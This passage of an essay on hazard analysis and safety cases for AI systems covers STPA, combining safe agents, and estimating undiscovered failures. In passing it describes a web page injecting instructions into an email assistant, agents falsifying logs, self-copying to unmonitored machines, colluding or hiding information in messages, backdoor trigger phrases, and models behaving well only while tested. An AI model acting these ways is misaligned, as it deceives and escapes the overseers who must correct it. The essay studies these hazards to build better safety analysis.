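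The system around a model is more promising, because engineers choose which components can communicate. They can let a hospital tool read patient records and display a warning, and give it no other connections. Even then, near-decomposability is not enough for safety. Simon's condition concerns how strongly components usually interact, but an accident may need only one interaction, so a safety case has to cover the worst message that each link allows. The link between the lander's legs and its engine software carried little more than a yes-or-no signal, and one wrong signal destroyed the spacecraft. A link that carries ordinary text between two AI agents can carry almost any instruction.

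A short trial can also miss effects that develop slowly. Clinicians may check a tool's warnings carefully during a two-week trial but trust them without checking a year later. If the trial treats the tool and the staff as separate parts, its results could become misleading after it ends, even if they were accurate at the time.

### Leveson's other complaints about safety cases

Leveson's published criticism of safety cases is mostly about how people use them. Hawkins summarises her complaints as confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached), writing the case after the design is finished, and treating it as paperwork. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some critics wrongly assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. This bias matters for completeness because someone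 who wants to show that a list of hazards is adequate has little reason to look for another.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He had helped develop the British offshore safety case system, so he was not neutral. He agreed with her that rigorous studies were scarce, partly because major accidents are too rare to show what a safety case prevented. He also cited a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved hazard identification. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing a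 safety case.

Leveson would rather regulators require specific procedures. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that some American companies favoured safety cases to avoid the rigorous hazard analysis they already had to do. She pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson had objected to this comparison because one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies run offshore platforms of very different designs. AI systems seem closer to the platforms, since their designs and uses vary widely and change quickly.

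Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied to Leveson that any system of regulation is open to confirmation bias because developers always choose what evidence to present. She answered that someone who has to follow a set process does not choose the evidence. Whether that is true depends on how much judgment the process requires, and her own method of hazard analysis requires a lot.

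### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and John Thomas set out this method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in their 2018 *STPA Handbook*. It looks for inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three AI systems. One was a Dutch tool, still in development, that uses linear regression to warn clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinician makes the final decision.

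1. *Define the losses, the boundary and the hazards.* A loss is a violation of something that people with a stake in the system value. Rismani and colleagues listed four: death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. They also drew boundaries around the activities that somebody could control, such as collecting the data, developing the model and using the alert. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, which is narrower than the usual "potential source of harm". One of theirs was that the clinician misdiagnoses the patient.
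2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, such as instructions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. If the hospital lets clinicians ignore the alert, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the tool is in effect controlling the clinicians, and the diagram has to change.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes each control action and asks how it could cause a hazard in a particular situation. There are four basic ways, which the table below illustrates with invented examples.
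4. *Find the loss scenarios.* The analyst then asks why a controller might act unsafely. A clinician might not understand what triggered the alert, or the model's developers might have no way to get answers from the team that collected the data. The analyst turns these scenarios into safety requirements.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | A clinician orders no blood test for a baby with sepsis |
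| The controller takes it when it causes harm | A clinician keeps drawing blood from a healthy baby because of false alarms |
| It comes at the wrong time | A clinician orders the test hours after the alert |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | A clinician stops antibiotics before the infection clears |

Rismani and colleagues point out that even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a baby could still die because a clinician misread or overtrusted an imperfect alert. STPA prompts the analyst to look for this because its diagram of the system includes the clinician. It also helps the analyst find the cause of a misdiagnosis. The training data might have omitted an unusual condition, the model might have learned badly, the clinician might have misunderstood the alert, or some combination of these might have occurred.

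The study shows that people can apply STPA to AI systems, but it doesn't show that STPA finds most of their hazards. For the sepsis tool, the researchers had a preliminary meeting with its developers and worked mainly from a published paper. They checked their results against the literature and with experts, and they say their types of loss scenario are not exhaustive.

### Comparisons with older methods

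Two older methods are the usual alternatives. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail and what effects each failure would have. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

According to *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides promoting STPA, controlled studies show that the method finds more causal scenarios, including "unknown unknowns". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That result is impressive for so little work, but the pilot doesn't show what the same engineers would have found with another method.

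Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner compared the three methods directly in a 2015 experiment with 21 students. The students applied all three to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took beginners longer, and they did not find it significantly easier or harder to use. In a later study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues used FMEA on a collision-avoidance system for cars that they had already analysed with STPA, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

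Scenario counts can also mislead. An analyst can raise the count by dividing one scenario into three, and ten minor scenarios may matter less than one fatal one. A comparison of two methods also leaves out any scenarios that both missed.

### Whether STPA escapes the closed world

In STPA's third step, the analyst asks whether a hazard could result if a controller takes an action, doesn't take it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. These four questions come close to covering every case, and ten control actions produce a list of only forty. But each answer also depends on the situation, and no step supplies a complete list of situations. STPA also makes the closed-world assumption about its control structure, because the analyst asks only about the actions in the diagram and not about influences left out of it.

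The contents of the diagram depend on who draws it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes the tool in its public register of algorithms. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices, then based an STPA on the maps. They report hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, declining performance and people's inability to contest a bad decision. A careful analyst might have guessed the first hazard, but people who handle complaints are more likely to know about the third, because it depends on how complaints work in practice.

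Analysts can also leave their own tools out of the diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a language-model tool that performs STPA. The diagram included the model, the software that checks its output, and an engineer on call. The hazards included a call to the model that nobody logs, a report that goes out with errors unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Redrawing the boundary revealed these hazards, but the analysis could still miss hazards outside the new boundary.

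An AI agent poses a harder problem because it can create influences that did not exist when the analyst drew the diagram. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, applies her ideas to loss of control over AI. Its author, who previously worked on risk modelling at AISI, writes that a capable agent can affect any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. It could falsify the logs its operator relies on, copy itself to an unmonitored machine, or influence the politicians who regulate it. Each of these actions would add an arrow to the diagram or break one the analyst relied on.

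Rismani and colleagues recognise a milder version of this problem. They found that updates, retraining and new uses could outpace a system's safeguards, so they added these to the loss scenarios analysts should consider. Open-ended use also made the boundary hard to draw. For a general image generator, "use of the demo" was too vague for them to identify which hazards anyone could control, so they analysed the making and sharing of a particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. This narrower scope made the analysis manageable, much as a safety case author might narrow the top claim.

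An analyst can add a constraint that the agent must not affect anything through a channel missing from the diagram. This is a claim about a residual class, but it is easier to support than "there are no other hazards", because engineers can close channels. They can disconnect a computer from the internet, remove its permissions and watch for unexpected traffic. But the agent can also affect things through the people who read its answers, and closing that channel would make it useless, so the analysis still has to consider what those people might do.

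### Joining STPA to GSN

STPA identifies hazards and requirements, and GSN shows how they support a claim of safety, so several researchers have combined the two. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) presents a reusable argument structure that accepts results from fault trees, FMEA or STPA. It links each hazard to its causes, then to a design change, and finally to evidence that the change works. Gleirscher and Carlan taught it to 18 master's students, and four of the six groups could use it directly. To keep the structure simple, they left out common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts.

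Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, follow STPA more closely. Their example is a train door controller. The top goal is that the controller is free from unacceptable risks leading to "identified accidents", of which there are three: a passenger falls out, a closing door hits someone, or passengers can't get out in an emergency. Below it are goals for three hazards:

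- The door closes on a person in the doorway.
- The door opens while the train is moving or not in a station.
- Passengers are unable to leave in an emergency.

The argument then goes from each hazard to unsafe control actions, their causes, and checkable requirements. One requirement is that the controller must open a partly open door if someone is in the doorway.

The three hazards do not cover a train that leaves the station with its door already open. A passenger could fall out even though the door hasn't closed on anyone or opened while the train was moving, and there is no emergency. Gleirscher and Carlan's version of the train door example includes this event. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani might reply that another system decides when the train may leave, but then the combined system needs a claim about how the two interact. The second and third hazards also create the conflict Leveson described,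 and the diagram has no goal for deciding which should take priority.

The diagram assumes that mitigating the identified hazards deals with the accidents "caused by these hazards". Read literally, this doesn't cover accidents with other causes, so it doesn't fill the gap. The diagram also assumes that the control structure provides the knowledge needed to identify unsafe control actions. The lists of accidents, hazards, unsafe actions and causes are all in context elements, like the list for the factory press. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that analysts commonly miss cases in STPA's last step.

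They suggest that certifiers could later treat these context elements as goals to verify. The developer would then have to give evidence that the control structure includes every relevant influence on the doors, and a reviewer could ask what stops the train from leaving with a door open.

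## Why parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Leveson argues from accidents. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, gives a mathematical version of the argument for AI agents, restating a theorem from another paper he published the same month. Cosimo Spera works at Minerva CQ, a California company, and has applied for a provisional patent, so he has a commercial interest in the framework. That interest matters more for the data than for the theorem, because anyone can check the proof in a minute.

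Spera starts with a finite list of capabilities, such as holding a document or being able to send email. An agent's *capability set* is whatever it has from the list. A *rule* has one or more preconditions and a result, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. The *closure* of a set is everything the agent can end up with by firing every rule that can fire, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. Some capabilities on the list are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

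The smallest case needs three capabilities: having an encrypted file (u₁), having its key (u₂), and reading the file (f), which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

1. Agent A has u₁. The rule can't fire without u₂, so the closure is {u₁} and A is safe.
2. Agent B has u₂. The rule can't fire without u₁, so the closure is {u₂} and B is safe.
3. Together they have u₁ and u₂. The rule fires and adds f, so the closure is {u₁, u₂, f} and the pair is unsafe.

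An auditor who examined the agents separately would correctly find each one safe. But if a safety case used those two findings as its only sub-claims, its conclusion that the pair is safe would be false.

The joint rule is essential because, if every rule had only one precondition, two safe agents would always be safe together. Anything the pair could reach would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and an agent with that capability could have reached the same result alone.

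### Listing the dangerous combinations

In this framework, adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe, because every rule that fired before still fires. A developer can therefore describe all the unsafe sets by listing only the minimally unsafe ones, which are the unsafe sets that would become safe on losing any one member. In the example, these are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. A finite list of capabilities has only finitely many minimally unsafe sets, and a group of agents that pool their capabilities is unsafe exactly when the pool contains at least one of these sets.

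The size of these sets determines what an audit can miss. If every set has one member, safe agents always combine safely. If a set has two members, two agents can each hold one and both pass when audited separately. If a set has three, three agents can each hold one, and an auditor who checks every pair will still find nothing wrong. Spera writes that any system with joint rules will have this problem. That claim is too strong, because a joint rule with a harmless result may create no danger.

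A program can compute a closure quickly, because the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules. Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method. This looks like a mistake, because under his definition a program only has to compute the closure of the set and then the closure with each member removed in turn. A set of ten capabilities needs 11 fast calculations. His claim could be true only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

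The claim relies on a similar one about minimal transversals. Given several committees, a transversal is a group of people that includes at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing anyone would leave some committee without a member in the group. It is easy to check whether one group is a minimal transversal, but hard to check whether a list of them is complete. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always check completeness in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles.

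Minimally unsafe sets are easier to list than transversals. Listing them is equivalent to finding the minimal sets of columns that identify every row of a database table. A known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the number of rules and the number of sets it finds. But there may be a great many sets. If an attack has 20 steps, and an agent can perform each with either of two tools, there are more than a million.

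### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using tools and found that 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency. His accounts of where the records came from conflict. In the original paper, they come from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, but in the follow-up, the same percentage describes sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities.

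Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of harm. A currency converter needs both an amount and an exchange rate, so a record of an agent converting dollars to euros contains a joint dependency, even though the conversion is harmless. Measuring danger would require counting the cases in which the result is forbidden and no single agent could have reached it.

Spera also compared programs that plan an agent's steps. A simple workflow planner made errors 38.2% of the time on cases with joint dependencies. The original account counts an error when a planner takes a step before all its preconditions are present. The follow-up redescribes these errors as safe sets that reach a forbidden result when combined. That is a different problem, because a dangerous combination has all its preconditions present. Spera's own planner made no errors, but it could not have made any, because his rules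 also defined what counted as an error.

In Spera's worked example, a billing agent has capabilities 1 to 5 and a payment agent has capabilities 1, 2 and 10. Capabilities 3 and 10 together give capability 12, which a security standard for card payments forbids. Spera describes both agents as safe alone. But another example from the same deployment includes a rule that capability 1 gives capability 3. If that rule applies here too, the payment agent can reach capability 12 on its own. Even with only 12 capabilities, overlooking one rule can change whether an agent is judged safe.

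### Unforeseen combinations and unforeseen capabilities

Spera presents his theorem as the first formal proof that agents can be safe alone and unsafe together. He grants that his counterexample is as small as possible, and that the correspondence between his joint rules and a standard kind of logical rule is not new. AI researchers had described the problem before he did. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate because people can misuse several safe models together. *AgentRFC* (2026) makes a similar point about the protocols that agents use to communicate, whose security properties can fail when two of them are connected.

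The framework is most useful for searching for combinations of tools that lead to a forbidden result. If a company has 40 tools and has written down what each one needs and produces, a program can find a chain of five rules that leads to such a result, even if nobody had thought of combining those tools. When the company adds a tool, a standard database method can update just the conclusions that depend on it.

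The program can't find a capability that nobody has named. If a model has an unlisted skill, or a customer's scaffolding lets it combine two tools in a way no rule describes, the calculation may still label the system safe without an error in any step. It assumes that the system can't reach a capability unless the listed rules lead to it, which is called the closed-world assumption. Reiter proved that this assumption never produces a contradiction for Horn rules, the type Spera uses, but a consistent list of rules can still be incomplete.

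Spera acknowledges other limits. The forbidden set is fixed, and the framework doesn't directly handle capabilities that are revocable or whose meaning depends on context. Sending an email, for instance, may be harmless or disastrous depending on its contents. And because adding capabilities never restores safety in the framework, a developer can't use an added capability to represent a second agent that watches the first and stops it.

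### What each part assumes about the others

The theorem also assumes that combined agents share everything. Real components often exchange much less, and engineers can specify what each one needs from the rest. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, describes the classical method, assume-guarantee reasoning. If one component guarantees property p assuming its surroundings guarantee q, and another guarantees q assuming p, then the two guarantee both properties when connected.

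This works, although it sounds circular, if each component meets its guarantee at every step as long as the other has met its own at all earlier steps, because then neither can be the first to fail. In the encrypted file example, agent A is safe only on the assumption that nobody gives it the key, but B's guarantees don't include keeping the key secret. An engineer who wrote out A's assumption and looked for the matching guarantee would notice that it was missing.

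Rushby objects that the people who design a component usually don't know what others will connect it to. They would need "prescience (or good fortune)" to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit. In 2011 he judged it infeasible to guarantee critical properties of a whole system by reasoning from its parts, and set out a research agenda to change that. He noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft and engines, not their components, because it has to consider how the components interact in a specific system.

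Rushby separates interactions through an unexpected pathway from unexpected behavior along a known one. Engineers can control unexpected pathways by partitioning. Aircraft once had a separate computer for each subsystem, such as the autopilot and the brakes, and modern aircraft whose subsystems share a computer use special software to keep them apart. For unexpected behavior along a known pathway, Rushby suggests monitoring and a search for the assumptions the design depends on.

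He demonstrates the search on a pair of identical controllers. A distributor sends each the same sensor reading, and a checker signals a fault if their outputs differ. The requirement is that whenever there is no fault signal, the output matches that of a perfect controller. Rushby used a model checker, a program that looks for ways a design can violate a requirement, and it found four:

- Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong output.
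- The distributor sends different readings, and a faulty controller happens to produce the same output as the other one.
- The distributor sends different readings, and two working controllers happen to produce the same output.
- The distributor sends the same wrong reading to both.

Each of these is a hazard, and the design depends on the assumption that it does not occur. Rushby proposed eliminating the third by sending the readings to the checker as well. He also proved that the design meets its requirement if none of the four occurs, which shows that the list of hazards is complete.

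The proof covers only what Rushby put in the model. For simplicity, he assumed that the checker never fails, and he left out causes that could disrupt both controllers at once, such as intense radiation. He writes that formal verification doesn't settle whether engineers have found all the hazards, and leaves that question to the safety case. A similar proof would be much harder for a language model, because nobody can describe its possible behavior as briefly as that of a controller that either follows its control law or doesn't.

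Some recent proposals apply these methods to the software around a model. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) describes small monitors that each enforce one property of an agent's actions. If the monitors watch separate kinds of event, they can run together without interfering, and checking the combination takes little work. If they share events, an engineer has to use assume-guarantee reasoning, and the work can grow exponentially. Either way, the combined system enforces only the properties that someone specified.

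Simpler rules for combining evidence can fail even for a listed property. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that builds a safety case automatically from claims about components. One example combines two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into a voting ensemble, and a "conservative" rule gives the ensemble the lower score. Suppose the scores mean that under attack the classifiers label 8 and 6 images in 10 correctly. There might be only 4 images that both label correctly. If the ensemble fails whenever they disagree, its score is then 0.4, so the rule needs a further claim about how their errors overlap to be conservative.

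### Dividing capabilities on purpose

Spera's theorem is usually a problem for a developer who wants to combine safe agents. But if a harm requires several capabilities at once, a developer can prevent it by keeping those capabilities apart. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems from agents with restricted information, computing power, authority and tools, connected by interfaces that people can inspect.

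Hyland and colleagues' clearest example is an assistant that reads private email, browses the web and sends messages. A malicious web page could instruct it to send the private email to a stranger. They would split these functions among three agents. One has access to the private data and produces restricted summaries, one reads web pages in an isolated environment, and one sends messages but receives only approved content. A verifier checks what passes between them. To steal the email, an attacker would then have to get information across an interface where the developer can log, filter or block it.

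Separating capabilities offers some protection against harms nobody has listed, whereas Spera's calculation requires knowing the rule that makes a combination dangerous. For example, keeping private data from every agent that can send messages blocks even unknown schemes that need both. The developer still has to guess which capabilities are worth separating, but that may be easier than foreseeing every way someone could combine them.

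This protection lasts only while the components stay separate. Hyland and colleagues accept that agents might collude, hide forbidden information in a permitted message, or reassemble a dangerous combination by delegating tasks to one another. They also state that the system can be unsafe even when every component satisfies its local contracts. They describe modularity as "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee" until researchers prove when local guarantees still hold as agents delegate tasks and interact in other ways.

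Separating capabilities doesn't prevent a harm that needs only one of them. For example, an agent that only had permission to send updates could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's.

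## How much hazard analyses miss and how the rest can be estimated

Nuclear engineers estimate how likely a reactor accident is by building a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the chances of equipment failures, operator errors and events such as earthquakes. The estimate leaves out anything missing from the model. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty". They treat gaps that engineers know about differently from gaps they don't.

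A plant's risk assessment might leave out earthquake damage, for instance, or accidents during shutdown. The operator can extend the model to cover the gap or do a bounding analysis, which shows that even the worst credible outcome would hardly change the total estimated risk. NRC staff check this work and will probably reject an application based on the assessment if the operator hasn't justified the gap. They expect more justification as the estimated risk approaches the NRC's guidelines.

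Nobody can do a bounding analysis for a hazard they haven't thought of. Drouin and colleagues leave these hazards to other methods, such as safety margins. A reactor building stronger than any listed accident requires may also withstand an unlisted one, but the extra strength doesn't measure the residual class. Even treating known gaps depends on imagination, because the guidance defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis.

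### What chemical plants missed

Chemical companies have analysed hazards formally for decades, so researchers can compare the results with what went wrong. For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which contributing factors four standard methods would have identified. The methods included FMEA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what could cause deviations such as high pressure or no flow.

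Suokas and Pyy estimated that the methods would have found 55% of the contributing factors, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human ones, and 33% of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had happened in each incident, so 55% may be too high. For AI, the 33% may be the most relevant figure, since many hazards depend on what people tell a model and what they do with its answers.

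*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises two other measurements Suokas made of HAZOP. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it is designed to look for and that at least one method in an experiment had found. It found only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. Part of the difference arises because the first figure excludes hazards outside HAZOP's scope. But accidents can also reveal hazards that every method missed, so comparing analyses only with each other is likely to overstate the share of hazards they find.

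A Danish project shows how a list grows when analysts change methods. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a small chemical unit from design to first operation:

1. A HAZOP led to 12 changes in the design. The team thought that later design work would have led to about half of them anyway.
2. An action error analysis, which asks what would happen if an operator did each step too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on, led to 23 more.
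3. A checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident reports revealed another hazard after 20 minutes.
4. Final checks and the first runs revealed 20 problems. Many were routine, such as leaking flanges, but one was "a serious oversight". A single electronic fault could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol.

The team had noticed the valve problem during design, but an ambiguous note led to an incomplete fix. Identifying a hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be controlled.

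Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety at Bielefeld University, thinks people are too quick to call completeness impossible. In his 2016 mailing-list post *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* he writes that any decent method includes an informal test of relative completeness. The Danish team's list of operator errors passes such a test, since it covers every way of getting a given step wrong and ends with "wrong action". But the list is complete only relative to the steps the team analysed, and the team missed one dangerous action because it had not analysed "recovery actions".

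American accident investigations also point to missed hazards. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor summarises 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people. The most common failing was not identifying credible causes. The source of these data, *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), attributes the failings to misapplication of the methods, whereas MacGregor blames HAZOP itself and promotes a rival method. In two case studies, HAZOP teams listed 58 and 67 causes, while the rival method listed 93 and 119. These counts don't show how many causes both methods missed. HAZOP teams also listed some causes that the rival's preparatory work could not have found, because only the site's staff knew about them.

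Baybutt (2003) defends the teams in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, giving ten reasons why even competent people miss accidents. They may dismiss a scenario because it has never happened at their plant, or overlook a chain of events that crosses several sections of the plant because they study one section at a time. Some accidents also involve phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. Baybutt doesn't give a miss rate, and the accident investigations can't provide one either, because they leave out plants where the analysis worked.

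### Unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, explicitly covers unknown hazards. It deals with dangers that arise when a vehicle's driving functions have no fault, for example when a camera works normally but its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios into four groups according to whether they are known or unknown, and hazardous or not.

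A manufacturer reduces the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting where the system operates. It reduces the unknown hazardous group by searching for hazardous scenarios, for instance with random simulations and long drives on public roads. Each one found moves into the known group, where engineers can work on it. The standard doesn't require the manufacturer to find them all, but the manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

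A common rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without an event, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. To show that unknown scenarios cause less than one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer must therefore drive about 30 million kilometres without one. The test driving also has to resemble future driving, and a software update that changes how the car interprets the road may make the earlier kilometres irrelevant.

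### Comparing the lists of two teams

Biologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with hazards. Suppose two teams analyse the same system independently. One finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, so together they have found 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its 24 are 60% of the total:

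total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

About four hazards therefore remain unfound.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Safety auditors matched the entries in the contractors' hazard logs halfway through the assessment and again at the end.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
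| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had apparently found 85% to 88% of the hazards, and together they had missed less than one. But their logs had contained 56 different hazards at the midpoint, more than the estimated total at the end. The contractors may have removed or merged entries, their designs may have changed, or the second auditor may have matched the entries more generously. The estimate depends on how entries are matched, because one contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, which could count as three hazards or one, where the other wrote "human error".

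The method also assumes that hazards are about equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 30 easy hazards and 30 hard ones. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 30 hazards, and about 24.6 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 37. The teams have found about 35 between them, so they would conclude that one or two are left, when the real number is nearly 25.

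AI safety teams are likely to have this problem, because they read the same papers, use similar threat models and often move between the same few companies. Two language models that search for hazards may share even more blind spots if their training text largely overlaps. Choosing very different teams reduces the problem but can introduce the opposite error. If one team looks mainly at cyberattacks and the other at medical advice, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will overestimate the total.

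### Counting failures that appeared once

A developer with only one team can use how often each type of failure occurs to estimate the chance of seeing a new type. Suppose testers run 500 sessions with a model, each session shows at most one type of failure, and 12 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new type is about 12/500, or 2.4%. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the idea to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

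If any one of the 500 sessions had come last, it would have shown a new type only if no other session had shown that type. This is true of exactly 12 sessions. If the sessions are independent and come from the same source as the next one, 12 in 500 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new type.

At a 2.4% chance per session, if the model then has a million similar sessions in a day, about 24,000 of them will show types of failure that the testers never saw. The estimate doesn't measure how many such types there are. A 2.4% chance could come from 2,400 types that each occur once in 100,000 sessions, or from a smaller number of more common ones.

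The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/*n*. For 500 sessions, that corresponds to an error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the estimator to study why models make up facts, gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but for 500 sessions it places the estimate only within about 23 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The error will often be much smaller, but the guarantee alone could support only a claim that the chance of a new type was below about 25%.

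The testers' definition of a "type" matters as much as it did for the two contractors. Suppose 60 of the 500 sessions go wrong. If the testers treat every failure as unique, the estimate is 60/500, or 12%. If they file all 60 under "misuse", the estimate is zero. They therefore need to define the categories before they see the results, preferably so that failures of the same type need the same fix.

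The estimate also ignores severity. The 12 rare types might all be minor failures, such as rude remarks. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives a version of the estimator that counts only "interesting" items, which a developer could use to count only severe failures. But a developer who had seen even one catastrophe in testing would be unlikely to release the model, so for any model close to release, both the count and the estimate would be zero. People also disagree about severity. Of the 35 hazards that both contractors in Caseley and colleagues' study identified, the contractors gave 23 the same rating, but rated two as negligible in one log and catastrophic in the other. Differences in design explained some of this disagreement. For example, one contractor used more toxic materials.

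### When the tests sample the wrong thing

Both estimates apply only to the system people examined. If a customer adds a web browser to a model, the new sessions come from a different population, and previously impossible failures may become common. A new version of the model can have the same effect, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network showed.

The population can also change without anyone altering the system. If a failure needs a trigger phrase, like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, and the testers don't know the phrase, they will learn no more about the failure from five million sessions than from 500. A capable model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over would be worse, because the difference between testing and use would be deliberate. More sessions make an estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

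### Forecasting rare behaviors

Some failures are on the hazard list but too rare to appear in a test. For example, a model that refuses a question about making chlorine gas might still answer it once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It forecasts rare failures by measuring this probability for each test query and looking at how the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.

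Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Increasing the number of queries tenfold halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could then foresee the problem before seeing any harmful answers. If *p* is the riskiest query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the harmful answer), −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

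They tested the forecasting method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

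Most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. These errors matter less when both the forecast and the true probability are tiny. In most of the experiments, the harmful output was also a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than instructions that would really help someone.

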